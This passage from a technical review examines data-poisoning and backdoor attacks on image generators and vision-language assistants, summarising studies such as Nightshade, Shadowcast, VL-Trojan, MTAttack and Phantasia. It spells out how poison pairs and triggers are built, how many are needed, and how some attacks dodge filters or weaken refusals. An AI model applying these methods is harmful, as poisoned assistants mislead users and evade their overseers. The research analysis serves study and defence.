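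One likely reason is that training no longer uses the old clean pairs. They determine where the model starts, but they don't counteract the poison. Only the related clean pairs in the new data do that, and there are few of them. About 0.16% of the original data was related to the concept (986,000 out of 600 million samples). If the new data had the same mix, 100,000 pairs would contain about 160 related ones, and 100 poison pairs would amount to a concept share of about 60%. With 50,000 new pairs, the 100 poison pairs would outnumber the related clean ones.

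The same reported number of poisons therefore describes quite different conditions. A small minority of false pairs was enough to poison the model trained from scratch, whereas by this estimate, false pairs made up a large part of what the larger models were currently learning about the concept when the attack succeeded.

Visual instruction tuning resembles the second case, because it updates already trained parts on comparatively little new data. LLaVA's instruction set was similar in size to the new data in the Nightshade tests. The 2% rule can't be right for a concept missing from such a set, because it implies that the attacker needs no poison pairs, when the attacker still has to overcome what the model learned earlier. More plausibly, the attacker needs a minimum number of poison pairs, set by the strength of the old association, plus a number that grows with the clean data in the current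 stage.

### Later tests

Several later studies poisoned text-to-image models in similar ways and found the same basic effect. Two of them come from the same Chicago laboratory. Ding and colleagues mixed 200 poison pairs into 20,000 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. When they poisoned "bird" with the features of a chandelier, the model drew chandeliers for "a photo of bird", but it still drew birds correctly when they poisoned "fish" instead.

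In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) went back to plain mismatched pairs, using 125 for each of 25 concepts in a training set of 12,500. On one of their two image collections, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on Stable Diffusion XL and 100% on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. The 125 pairs per concept were far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 in the original experiments, but the training set was also much smaller.

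They varied the count for a related attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1, in which altered images lead a captioning model to write the false captions:

| Poison pairs per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The first 25 pairs cause most of the damage. However, the researchers poisoned 25 concepts at once, so at the highest number of pairs a quarter of all the training data was poison. Some of the failures they counted may reflect general damage to the model. Ding and colleagues found such damage when they gave each of 100 concepts 40 mismatched pairs, a total of 8% of the data. For unpoisoned concepts, the share of pictures that matched their prompts fell from 90% to 66%. It fell to 34% with 500 poisoned concepts, but 40% of the data was then poison. The drop was similar whether the poisoned concepts were common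 or less common nouns.

Ding and colleagues' results also raise a doubt about why Nightshade's optimised pairs work. With 100 concepts poisoned and 40 pairs for each, mismatched pairs cut accuracy on those concepts to 64%, while Nightshade pairs cut it only to 81%. In the original study, Nightshade pairs were much stronger than mismatched ones. The results may differ because Ding and colleagues used a model to generate their mismatched pictures from a short, fixed prompt, which probably made them more alike than pictures from the web. If so, much of Nightshade's advantage comes from using uniform pictures, and the hidden pixel changes mainly make the poison harder to see.

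According to the University of Cambridge, the detector in *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the hidden changes.

Jang and colleagues found independent support for concept sparsity while trying to make a model add a company's logo to its pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 3,000 images. To get the logo into pictures of all kinds, they had to put it in much of the training data, and even when every training image carried it, it appeared in only 45% of new pictures. When they put the logo only on backpacks and prompted the model for backpacks, it appeared in 48.5% of pictures with 5% of the data poisoned (about 150 images) and in 8.5% with 1% poisoned (about 30 images). Targeting one concept therefore achieved a similar rate with about 95% fewer poisoned images.

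### Errors spread to related concepts

A model that learns to draw cats for "dog" may also draw them for "puppy" or "husky", even if no poison pair contains those words. Shan and colleagues measured this effect by grouping 2,000 concepts according to how far their text embeddings were from that of the poisoned concept. With 100 poison pairs, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept and 76% on the five closest ones. The rate was 69% for the next 13, 22% for the 52 after those, and 5% for the remaining 1,929, though the model would get some of those images wrong even without poison.

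Poisoning one concept can also affect others that are only indirectly linked to it. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on prompts for a dragon and for a painting by Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator, but it could still draw a chair. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) tested poisoning meant to make harmless prompts produce unsafe pictures. It also reports that the effect spread to prompts the attacker hadn't chosen, and identifies conceptual similarity as an important cause.

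Spread to related concepts lets an attack work on wordings that the attacker didn't plan for, but it also makes the attack easier to notice. A company that wants to discredit only the Orvane may end up with a model that also gets the company's own kettles wrong.

### What changes when the model reads pictures

The direction of the false link matters when an attacker moves from text-to-image models to assistants. A Nightshade pair meant to produce stoves for the prompt "kettle" links the text "kettle" to the features of a stove. An assistant trained on the same pair would tend to call a stove a kettle. To make it call a kettle a stove, the attacker has to link the features of a kettle to the text "stove".

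Existing Nightshade images probably wouldn't work even for the reverse task. Wu and colleagues note that the images' hidden changes don't carry over to vision-language models, which still describe what a person sees, so the attacker has to compute new changes for the assistant's own vision encoder. Plain mismatched image-caption pairs don't depend on a particular encoder, but automatic recaptioning usually corrects them.

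The clean data that counteract the poison also differ. In a text-to-image model, the poison targets a word, so the pairs that oppose it are those with "kettle" or something similar in the caption. In an assistant, the poison targets the features of a picture, so a photo of a kitchen with a kettle on the counter may help slightly even if its caption is only "our new flat". The effect is small because that caption doesn't teach the word "kettle". Counts of words in captions are therefore an imperfect guide to how sparse a concept is for an assistant. It would be more accurate to count the training images whose features resemble those of the target and check what their texts call it.

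### Predictions for assistants

If the pattern from text-to-image models carries over, assistants should misdescribe rare concepts more readily than common ones after training on the same number of poison pairs. A fair test would vary only the number of clean images of the original concept in the data, keeping the number of poison pairs, the dataset and the destination concept fixed. A test on a few famous people or popular products, such as those in Shadowcast, the first attack of this kind on assistants, can't show whether rarity matters unless it varies how often they appear in the data.

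The number of poison pairs needed should also grow with the amount of related clean data, regardless of the dataset's total size. This prediction is the most in doubt, because researchers have since found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents worked on language models even as the clean data grew.

The Nightshade results suggest counting the clean images used in instruction tuning separately from those used in pretraining. An experimenter could take two assistants pretrained on very different numbers of kettle images and tune them on identical data with identical poison. If only the tuning data matters, both should fail about equally often. If pretraining still reduces the poison's effect, the assistant pretrained on fewer kettle images should fail more often.

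Finally, errors should spread to similar objects. An assistant that calls the Orvane a camping stove should make the same mistake with other kettles, less often with teapots, and hardly ever with toasters. For an assistant, similarity probably depends on image features, so a coffee pot that looks like the Orvane could be more at risk than an unusual kettle that doesn't. Testing only the target and a general benchmark would miss these errors, since they would hardly change the score on a benchmark with few kettles.

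## 2024: The first few-sample attack on assistants, Shadowcast

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presented the first poisoning attack that makes an assistant misdescribe unmodified pictures. With 50 poisoned image-caption pairs, the researchers got LLaVA-1.5 to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in more than 95% of new photos of Trump. Each pair looks correct to a person because the picture shows Biden and the caption names him. However, the researchers mixed the 50 pairs into only 3,500 clean ones, about half a percent as many examples as LLaVA-1.5's developers used for instruction tuning.

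### Making a poison pair

The attacker starts with a photo of Biden. One model captions it, and a language model rewrites the caption to clearly mention Biden. The attacker then changes the photo's pixels slightly, until the vision encoder computes nearly the same features for it as for a photo of Trump.

Xu and colleagues write the search for the altered photo as:

minimise ‖ F(x_p) − F(x_o) ‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖ x_p − x_d ‖_∞ ≤ ε

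- x_d is the clean picture of the destination concept (Biden).
- x_o is a picture of the original concept (Trump).
- x_p is the poison picture that the attacker is looking for.
- F is the vision encoder, so F(x_p) is the list of features it computes for the poison picture.
- ‖ · ‖₂ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers: square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
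- ‖ · ‖_∞ is the largest change to any single colour value in the picture.
- ε is the limit on that change, which the attacker sets low enough that people don't notice it.

Suppose an encoder computed only two features and gave (0, 5) for the Biden photo and (3, 1) for the Trump photo. The distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the pixel changes move the Biden photo's features to (2.9, 1.2), the distance falls to about 0.2, and the rest of the assistant receives almost the same input as it would for the Trump photo.

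Invisible changes can have this effect because the attacker can make so many of them. A picture at LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 by 336 pixels has about 339,000 colour values, three per pixel. The attacker can shift each value slightly in whichever direction brings the picture's features closer to the target, and the small effects add up inside the encoder.

At a distance of zero, the connector and language model receive the same input from the poison picture as from a photo of Trump, so the pair affects them in the same way as a Trump photo with the caption "Joe Biden". A perfect Shadowcast pair is therefore a dirty-label pair with a hidden mismatch, and plain mismatched pairs should work at least as well if nobody removes them. Xu and colleagues hid the mismatch because developers select instruction data more carefully than pretraining data and are therefore more likely to catch an obvious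 one.

The method relies on the common practice of freezing the vision encoder during instruction tuning. The attacker needs a copy of that encoder, but not of the connector or the language model. Xu and colleagues took an average of 86 seconds to make each poison picture on a single graphics card, so making 50 would take a little over an hour.

Shadowcast falsely links images to a name, the reverse of Nightshade's link from a word to images, so it has to work on many different photos of Trump instead of on one word. Xu and colleagues matched each Biden photo with a randomly chosen Trump photo so that the poison pairs imitated a range of Trump pictures. The captions varied (one describes Biden in military uniform with a sword, looking like Napoleon), but they all named Biden. That consistency probably helps the attack, as it did with Nightshade.

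### Four tasks and 3,500 clean pairs

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. A *label attack* makes the assistant misname what an image shows. A *persuasion attack* makes it give a misleading account, such as an argument that junk food has health benefits. Persuasion attacks have no real counterpart in CLIP, which doesn't write text.

| Original concept | Destination concept | Kind of attack |
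|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Label |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | Label |
| Junk food | Healthy and nutritious food | Persuasion |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Persuasion |

Some of these concepts were narrower than their names suggest. For example, the junk food pictures came from web searches for hamburgers and fries, so the results are weak evidence about other junk food, such as doughnuts.

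For each concept, the researchers hand-picked about 200 pictures to make poison pairs. They set aside another 200 of each original concept for testing. They then trained models with 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 150 or 200 poison pairs added to the clean data. Most experiments used LLaVA-1.5, and some used MiniGPT-v2, an assistant with a different encoder and language model.

The clean data came from an earlier assistant, *MiniGPT-4*. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) had their model describe 5,000 random pictures from Conceptual Captions in detail, used ChatGPT to repair the descriptions, then checked the results by hand and kept about 3,500. Training on this set took seven minutes on one graphics card and stopped the model from producing repetitive and broken sentences. A few thousand clean examples can thus noticeably change how a pretrained assistant answers.

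### Wrong names

For the label attacks, the researchers showed the trained model a test picture and asked who the person was or what the warning light meant. An answer counted as a success only if it mentioned the destination concept and not the original one. This is stricter than the Nightshade study's measure, which counted any picture of the wrong thing.

With 30 poison pairs, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the rate was over 95% for Trump and over 80% for the engine light. The poisoned models' answers were fluent and specific. One said that an orange light meant the car needed refuelling soon, although the picture showed the word "CHECK". A driver who believed this might fill the tank and ignore an engine fault.

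The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on GQA and VizWiz, two general tests of answering questions about pictures. This suggests the attack causes little general damage, but it doesn't show whether a model that misidentifies Trump as Biden also misnames other politicians.

The two label tasks may also have been fairly easy because each involved a similar pair. Trump and Biden are both older men usually photographed in suits, often at a podium, and the two warning lights are both small dashboard symbols. *MP-Nav* (Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) later strengthened Shadowcast, partly by choosing similar concepts. A less similar pair, such as an electric kettle and a camping stove, could require more poisoned samples.

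### Misleading accounts

A persuasive answer can support the attacker's claim without using any particular word, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer in the persuasion tasks agreed with the claim. They asked the assistant whether the food in the picture was healthy, or whether the activity was good for physical health. Human raters agreed with GPT-3.5 in 99% of the 270 cases they checked for each task.

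Xu and colleagues report that both attacks worked on LLaVA-1.5, but the video game result has to be compared with what the model did before poisoning. After training on clean data alone, it already called playing video games good for physical health in about half of the test pictures. If a poisoned model did so in 180 of 200 pictures, the attack success rate would be 90%, but that would be only about 80 more pictures than with the clean model. The same caution applies to MiniGPT-v2, for which Xu and colleagues report success rates above 50% on all four tasks with 50 poison pairs. If the clean version of that model also called video games healthy half the time, a rate just above 50% on that task would be very little evidence that the attack worked.

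*Shadowcast* interprets the 50% baseline as a sign that the model started out neutral on video games. It could also reflect a tendency to answer "yes". *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, noted that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions because its training data contained too few such questions. The 3,500 clean pairs are all descriptions, so training on them could have revived this tendency. In both persuasion tasks, "yes" was also the answer the attacker wanted. A question where the attacker wanted "no" would have separated the two explanations.

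A tendency to say yes can't explain all of the results, though, because the poisoned models also invented matching details. Asked about a hamburger and fries, one described broccoli with chicken or beef. The feature-matching objective should produce this kind of error, because the model learns to associate a burger's features with text about healthy meals, including their ingredients. These invented details also limit how persuasive the answer can be, since the user can see that there is no broccoli on the plate.

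The video game answers were more varied. In one, the poisoned model described a girl playing with a toy, perhaps a toy car, again misidentifying what the picture showed. In another, it correctly recognised a video game and praised it for improving coordination and reflexes. A user would find that kind of answer harder to reject, because nothing in the picture contradicts it. But a clean model that approves of video games half the time might have given a similar answer.

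Eleven people rated answers from a clean model and from models trained with 50 and 100 poison pairs, scoring each from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. The poisoned answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant. Relevance fell slightly for junk food, which is consistent with the model mentioning vegetables that weren't in the picture. Raters were told to ignore whether an answer was right about the attacker's claim, so a reply that called junk food healthy because it contained cucumber could score high on relevance if the picture showed cucumber. The ratings show that the answers read well, but nobody measured whether they changed readers' minds about burgers or video games.

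### Other questions, encoders and image processing

An attack that worked with only one exact question would be of little use, so Xu and colleagues tried three different questions for each task. None had appeared in the training data, and the attack still worked. The poison captions were descriptions rather than answers to questions, so the assistant had learned to link image features with a concept and could use that link in a new kind of reply.

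Shadowcast also tested attackers who don't have the target model's encoder. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on poison pictures made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and more poison pairs usually made it stronger. In the junk food task with pictures made on MiniGPT-v2, however, adding poison didn't consistently raise the success rate. Pictures made for LLaVA-1.5 were also less effective against MiniGPT-v2.

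This transfer matters for newer assistants whose developers train the encoder along with the rest of the model. According to Liu and Zhang, who developed the BadVision attack on encoders, LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder and the MiniGPT models use a different one called EVA. If pictures made for one encoder partly work on another, they may well still work after modest further training of the same encoder. Xu and colleagues didn't test that case.

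Ordinary image processing could also destroy the hidden changes. Many training pipelines resize and crop pictures at random, which moves the altered pixels around, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Shadowcast worked on all four tasks with random resizing and cropping, and on three of the four after JPEG compression. It did better when the researchers accounted for the processing while making the pictures. But they mostly tested these conditions one at a time. An attacker who publishes pictures on the web may face an unknown encoder, compression and cropping together, which could weaken the attack more than any one of them does.

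### A second team's test

Liu and Zhang also ran Shadowcast themselves as a comparison for BadVision, keeping most of the original settings. They tried to make LLaVA-1.5 describe pictures of golden retrievers as a cat lying on a rug with a toy banana. The attack succeeded on 86% of new dog pictures with the 7-billion-parameter version and 88% with the 13-billion-parameter version. On pictures that weren't meant to trigger the attack, the false description appeared 1.3% and 2.8% of the time.

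These results confirm that the method works for people outside the original team and on an everyday subject. They also reduce the concern that errors spread to other pictures, although errors could still be frequent on a few similar subjects, such as other breeds of dog, without showing in the average over all other pictures.

When Liu and Zhang made the poison from random pictures instead of dog pictures, so that the model should have mistaken almost anything for the cat, the success rate was only about 3.5%. Real cats among the test photos might account for that. The difference shows that the attack works much better when it concentrates on one concept. Dog pictures have features in common, so each poison pair reinforces the others, whereas random pictures share very little, and the same amount of poison has to work against everything the model has learned about images.

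Liu and Zhang consider this a weakness of Shadowcast, but it suits an attacker who wants false answers about only one product.

### Fifty out of how many?

In the abstract of the conference paper, Xu and colleagues describe the attack as effective with "as few as 50 poison samples". In their training data, 50 poison pairs amount to about 1.4% (50 ÷ 3,500). The instruction data that Liu and colleagues assembled for LLaVA-1.5 has about 665,000 examples, so 50 poison pairs would make up less than 0.01% of it. To keep the rate at 1.4%, an attacker would need about 9,500 poison pairs (665,000 × 50 ÷ 3,500). *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an even larger set, with 22 million examples.

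| Instruction data | Examples | Rate with 50 poison pairs | Poison pairs needed for the same rate as in Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 3,500 | 1.4% | 50 |
| LLaVA | 158,000 | 0.03% | about 2,300 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 665,000 | 0.0075% | 9,500 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 22,000,000 | 0.0002% | about 314,000 |

Making 9,500 poison pictures would take the researchers' graphics card about nine and a half days. Getting that many pictures of one subject into a dataset without anyone noticing would be harder.

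The last column of the table is only a forecast that assumes success depends on the poison rate. If success depended on the poison count, 50 pairs would be enough in every row. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poison pairs but always used the same 3,500 clean ones, so the count and the rate rose together, and we can't determine from their results which one success depends on.

Shadowcast also didn't vary or report how many clean pictures of the original concept the data contained. The number was probably tiny, because in the collection that Nightshade analysed, most concepts had related captions in fewer than 0.2% of pairs, and 0.2% of Shadowcast's 3,500 pairs is seven. If that is roughly right for Trump or the engine light, the 50 poison pairs outnumbered the related clean pairs by at least seven to one. The attack would then have used few samples in absolute terms, but a far larger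 share of the concept's data than the 2% that Nightshade needed against a model trained from scratch.

The effect of a larger dataset would depend on what it adds. If pictures of Trump grew in proportion to everything else, LLaVA-1.5's data would contain 190 times as many, and far more examples would contradict the false link that the poison teaches. But much of that data consists of short questions about everyday scenes and other material that has little to do with Trump. These examples lower the poison rate without directly contradicting the false link, so the number of poison pairs needed could be well below 9,500.

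Even unrelated examples might weaken the poison by spreading it over more training steps. LLaVA-1.5 trains on batches of 128 examples. In the Shadowcast experiment, one pass through the data took about 28 steps, with an average of nearly two poison pairs per step. With 50 poison pairs among 665,000 examples, a pass would take about 5,200 steps, and a poison pair would appear only about once every 100 steps. The training in between could partly undo each pair's effect, although the study did not measure this.

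The model's starting point also complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues seem to have taken the finished LLaVA-1.5, already trained on its 665,000 examples, and trained it further on the small poisoned set. Their models scored around 59.5 on GQA. LLaVA-1.5's developers had reached 62.0 with training data that included 72,000 GQA examples, but a nearly identical model trained without those examples scored only 51.4. Training on 3,500 picture descriptions could hardly have raised the score from 51.4 to 59.5.

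That situation is realistic, but it differs from an attack on the original instruction data. For example, a kitchen shop might adapt a finished assistant using a few thousand product photos from its suppliers. If one supplier slipped in 50 poison pairs, they would make up about the same share of the data as Xu and colleagues' did, and the assistant's earlier training wouldn't be repeated to counteract them. The same 50 pairs could be far less of a threat to the company that builds the original assistant. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large number of clean examples can dilute the poison until an attack fails, and *BackdoorVLM* reports a success rate of 0% for Shadowcast with 20,000 clean examples.

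A small dataset makes the attack stronger but also easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues checked all their descriptions by hand. A reviewer who did the same with the poisoned set would find nothing wrong with any single pair, but would see Joe Biden in about one picture in 70, which is odd for a random sample of the web. In a set of 665,000 examples, a human reviewer would not notice 50 pictures of Biden but might notice 9,500, which is about the same share. Xu and colleagues claim stealth for individual pairs, and their survey asked people about the assistant's answers rather than the poison pictures. Software can also look for patterns across pairs, and *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that this exposes most Shadowcast poison.

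## 2024 to 2026: From visible triggers to persons and objects as triggers

Shadowcast works on ordinary photos, but most other attacks on instruction tuning since 2024 have been backdoors, which need a trigger in the input. The early triggers were patterns and odd phrases that an ordinary user would never supply. Later triggers include common objects, such as a dog or a beach, so an unmodified photo can activate the backdoor. Success rates are often close to 100%, but the attacks differ greatly in what the attacker has to control. Some attacks, such as ImgTrojan, instead use poisoned image-text pairs to weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

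### Why a trigger is easier to teach than a changed concept

In the Orvane example, 100 photos labeling the kettle a camping stove conflict with 5,000 correctly described ones. If the attacker puts a yellow square in the corner of the 100 photos, the model can fit both groups by answering "stove" when the square is there and "kettle" when it isn't. The 5,000 clean photos don't contradict this false rule because none of them has a yellow square. That would explain why Carlini and Terzis's 300 patched pairs worked about as well on CLIP in a large dataset as in a small one.

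The argument depends on the model being able to tell marked photos from unmarked ones. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it often can't when the vision encoder is frozen, because the encoder computes almost the same features for a photo with and without a simple trigger. Suppose an encoder with only two features gives (3, 1) for a kettle and (3, 1.1) for the same kettle with a yellow square. The rest of the model then has to turn nearly identical numbers into "kettle" for the clean pairs and "stove" for the poisoned ones, so the clean data do contradict the poison.

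Liang and colleagues therefore designed a trigger for the encoder. They computed a pattern that moves a photo's features far from their original position and makes the features of all marked photos similar. In the example, every marked photo might end up near (−4, 6), where there are no clean photos.

They tested this on OpenFlamingo, an open-source assistant, training only the layers that connect the frozen encoder to the frozen language model. They poisoned 116 training examples, 0.5% of the total, by putting the pattern in the photo and a short, odd string of characters in the question, and changing the answer to say that the image showed a banana. The trained model then gave the banana answer for 99.8% of new photos that came with both triggers.

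In a further test with half as many poison pairs, they varied the trigger:

| Image trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple patch | 0.7% |
| Pattern that only makes marked photos alike | 17% |
| Pattern that only separates marked photos from clean ones | 89% |
| Pattern that does both | 97% |

Separation from the clean photos accounts for most of the effect, as expected from the argument. The full method succeeded more than 80% of the time with 23 poison pairs, or 0.1% of the data.

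Liang and colleagues also planted 116 pairs in a dataset about three times as large, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. This again suggests that extra clean data don't weaken a well-separated trigger. However, the second dataset was for a different task, spotting differences between two pictures, and a success rate this close to the maximum could hide some weakening.

The attacker only has to plant data, but needs a copy of the assistant's encoder to compute the pattern. Patterns computed on three other encoders succeeded 1%, 1% and 65% of the time. Adding the text trigger raised all three rates to at least 97%, but then the question must also contain the odd characters. A customer who asks a normal question about a normal photo of her kettle would not set off this backdoor.

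### Several triggers, each with its own false description

In *MTAttack* (2025), Wang, Pang and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in one round of training. Each trigger is a pattern spread over the whole photo and tied to its own false description. In the main test, one pattern made the assistant describe any photo as Joe Biden saluting at a veterans' memorial. Three others produced descriptions of Elon Musk in a Tesla factory, Hillary Clinton at a summit and Taylor Swift near a festival stage.

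Several triggers can interfere with each other. When the researchers used four simple wave patterns as triggers on LLaVA-1.5, the assistant gave the false description assigned to the trigger only 28% of the time on one set of photos. In another 69% of cases, it gave a description assigned to one of the other three triggers. The attacker could make the assistant give a false description but couldn't choose which one.

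MTAttack computes all the patterns together to keep them apart. It treats the photos marked with each pattern as a group with its own centre in the encoder's feature space, and the clean photos as group 0. For a photo marked with pattern *i*, the attacker tries to raise this fraction:

exp(s(i, i)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

Here s(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the marked photo's features and the centre of group *k*, and the sum runs over all groups, including the clean one. The fraction has the same form as the probability in CLIP's training loss. It is high only when the photo is close to its own group and far from the others. A second term pulls each group's photos closer together.

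Wang and colleagues found that photos marked with the "Biden" pattern don't have to resemble photos of Biden. The model can place them in an empty region of its feature space, like a kind of object it has never seen, and training then attaches the false description to that region. Training can attach almost any other response in the same way. On Qwen2.5-VL, patterns first used to trigger descriptions of people also worked about 94% to 99% of the time when the researchers trained the model to respond with road signs, website links or harmful instructions.

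With four triggers, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen2.5-VL. It used 800 poisoned images per trigger, 3,200 in total, so it isn't a few-sample attack by Shadowcast's standard. As with VL-Trojan, the attacker only needs to plant data and have a copy of the encoder, and an unmodified photo wouldn't set off any of the backdoors.

The paper also compares attacks that use triggers with attacks that change concepts. On LLaVA-1.5, Shadowcast succeeded 99% of the time with one target but about 82% with two or four, while MTAttack stayed above 99% in every case. Part of the gap may come from the choice of concepts, which matters for Shadowcast but hardly affects MTAttack, because its trigger pattern works on any photo.

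Further training on clean data also did little to remove the backdoors in Qwen2.5-VL, which still worked more than 80% of the time after training on twice as many clean samples as there had been poisoned ones. By contrast, a short round of clean training had removed most of the effect of Yang and colleagues' trigger-free attack on CLIP. The models and amounts of data differ, but this is what one would expect if clean photos correct a false description of sheep without changing the response to an unfamiliar pattern.

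### Hiding the poison and hiding the answer

VL-Trojan and MTAttack use dirty-label pairs, which are easy to recognise. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a clean-label backdoor that changes images in the dataset but no captions. The paper counts Shadowcast as dirty-label because its attacker also writes new captions.

The attack is meant to make an assistant describe people as dogs whenever a photo contains the trigger, which is again a computed pattern. Each poison picture needs a true caption that teaches the false answer, so it would show a dog and have a caption about a dog. The attacker uses an image-generating model to redraw the most important part of the picture. The picture still looks natural, but its features become more like those of a photo of people that contains the trigger. In training, the assistant learns to connect those features with "dog".

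On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned and nearly 80% with 4%. At the default rate of 5%, it succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on four assistants. Clean-label methods designed for image classifiers succeeded at most 15% of the time on the same captioning task. Guo and colleagues suggest that those methods put too little information into the picture, since an assistant has to produce a whole description instead of choosing a category.

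Hiding the poison this well takes more poisoned data. VL-Trojan exceeded 80% attack success by poisoning 0.1% of the data, and CBV needed about 40 times that rate for a similar result. Part of the difference arises because CBV's attacker doesn't know which encoder the assistant uses and computes everything on a standard CLIP model. The attacker needs access only to the data, but someone still has to add the pattern to a photo before the assistant describes the people in it as dogs.

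In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) tried to hide the false answer instead. They first showed that several earlier backdoors are easy to catch because they keep producing the same text. Filtering out words that don't fit the rest of an answer cut the success rate of one attack, TrojVLM, from 98% to 2%.

With Phantasia, the trigger makes the assistant answer a secret question about the photo instead of the user's question. For example, a driving assistant asked to name the closest object might name the second closest. Because the answer describes something in the photo, it looks like an ordinary mistake. The secret question has to suit most photos. If it were "Which sport are the people playing?", the assistant would keep replying that nobody was playing a sport, and the repetition would reveal the attack.

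In Tran and Nguyen's study, the trigger is visual noise like the grain in a photo taken in poor light. They argue that naturally noisy photos could therefore activate the backdoor, which would affect ordinary users. But the attacker in their study is a dishonest company that trains and distributes the model. The training uses a second model as a teacher and a special loss function, so the results don't show what someone could achieve by planting data alone.

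### Ordinary objects as triggers

Some researchers used things that a camera can record as triggers, instead of patterns added to an image. Tran and Nguyen's overview of earlier work includes one attack triggered by a physical object and another by an object's colour. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used common subjects of photos, including dogs, beaches, snow, men, women and children.

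Their first attack makes the assistant add a fixed phrase to its answer whenever the chosen subject is prominent in the photo. A small classifier scores how strongly each training image shows the subject, such as a dog. The attacker adds the phrase to the descriptions of the highest-scoring 1% of images. In three photo collections, LLaVA-1.5 added the phrase for 96% to 100% of photos with a prominent dog. In one collection, another assistant, BLIP-2, added it for 75% of photos with a prominent man and 86% of those with a prominent woman.

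A user with an unmodified photo of a dog would be affected. She would mostly get a correct description with something extra in it, such as a web address, which the researchers also tried. This differs from Shadowcast's result because the model still identifies the dog correctly.

The high success rate depends on control of training. Shen and colleagues used this loss:

loss = average loss on clean samples + γ × average loss on poisoned samples

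The factor γ sets how much weight the poisoned group gets. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with γ at 1, 33% at 10, 67% at 100 and 100% at 1,000. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, a γ of 1 gives the poisoned 1% as much total weight as the clean 99%, so each poisoned sample counts 99 times as much as a clean one. If the training code follows the formula, an attacker who could only plant data would have far less influence than in the test with γ at 1, where the attack never succeeded.

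The attacker's second advantage is control over the whole dataset. The poisoned descriptions replace the clean ones for all the photos that show the subject most clearly, so no prominent dog in the training data has a normal description to contradict them. An outsider who adds 100 photos to a public dataset can't change the descriptions of the dogs already in it, and would need an unusual pattern as the trigger to avoid that contradiction.

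The second attack in the paper makes an assistant stop recognising cats, even though the data used to plant the backdoor contains no cats. The researchers suppressed the internal signals that a helper model associated with cats, and the assistant often described cats as dogs or other animals. The success rate rose from 34% to 99% as the training collection grew, but any caption without the word "cat" counted as a success. The attack works by intervening directly in the model's training, without poison pairs.

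In *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2025) also used no added trigger. They trained assistants to insert a promotional slogan when the answer concerns a chosen object, whatever photo or question the user supplies. They report that this worked on five models with three objects and two slogans. The maker of a rival kettle could use this attack to advertise, but it too requires the attacker to run a special training method.

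The table compares the four attacks for which the papers give both the amount of poison and the success rate.

| Attack | Assistant | Amount of poison | What sets it off | Success | Unmodified photo affected? | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | OpenFlamingo | 116 pairs (0.5%) | Computed pattern and odd phrase | Over 99% | No | Data, with a copy of the encoder |
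| MTAttack | LLaVA-1.5 | 3,200 images for four triggers | Any of four computed patterns | 98% to 99% | No | Data, with a copy of the encoder |
| CBV | LLaVA-1.5 | 2% to 5% | Computed pattern on a photo of people | 60% to 86% | No | Data |
| Concept-guided | LLaVA-1.5 | 1% | A prominent dog | 96% to 100% | Yes | Training |

Unlike any of the four, Shadowcast affects ordinary photos through planted data alone, which makes it more relevant to the Orvane than attacks with higher success rates. The concept-guided attack's 1% is also nearly 5,700 pairs on COCO, the largest collection in those tests.

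Comparisons between Shadowcast and these attacks need care. Shen and colleagues describe Shadowcast as relying on changes to pixels, and Tran and Nguyen list its trigger as noise, but the original attack alters only the training pictures. Shen and colleagues seem to have altered the test photos as well, so their success rates for Shadowcast, 84% to 89% on LLaVA-1.5, probably don't measure the original attack.

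### A face as a trigger, and poison as protection

A person's face can also act as a trigger. *DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who collects another person's photos from social media, adds text about the person's name, possessions and relationships, and trains an assistant on both. If the assistant is public, anyone who uploads a new photo of that person can learn who the person is.

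The researchers built a dataset with about 25 images per person and trained LLaVA-1.5 on part of it. The model then identified the person in 94% of the new photos it was asked to describe. A private individual is an extreme case of concept sparsity, since the model has probably never seen any description of them that a small set of photos would have to override.

DP2-VL uses poisoning as a defence against assistants trained to identify people from their photos. Before posting photos, the owner changes their pixels slightly so that the features entering the language model point in nearly the opposite direction to those of the originals. An assistant trained on the altered photos associates the person's name with the altered features. An ordinary photo of the same person produces different features, so the assistant fails to give the person's name, possessions or relationships.

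The protection works well only if nearly all the photos are altered:

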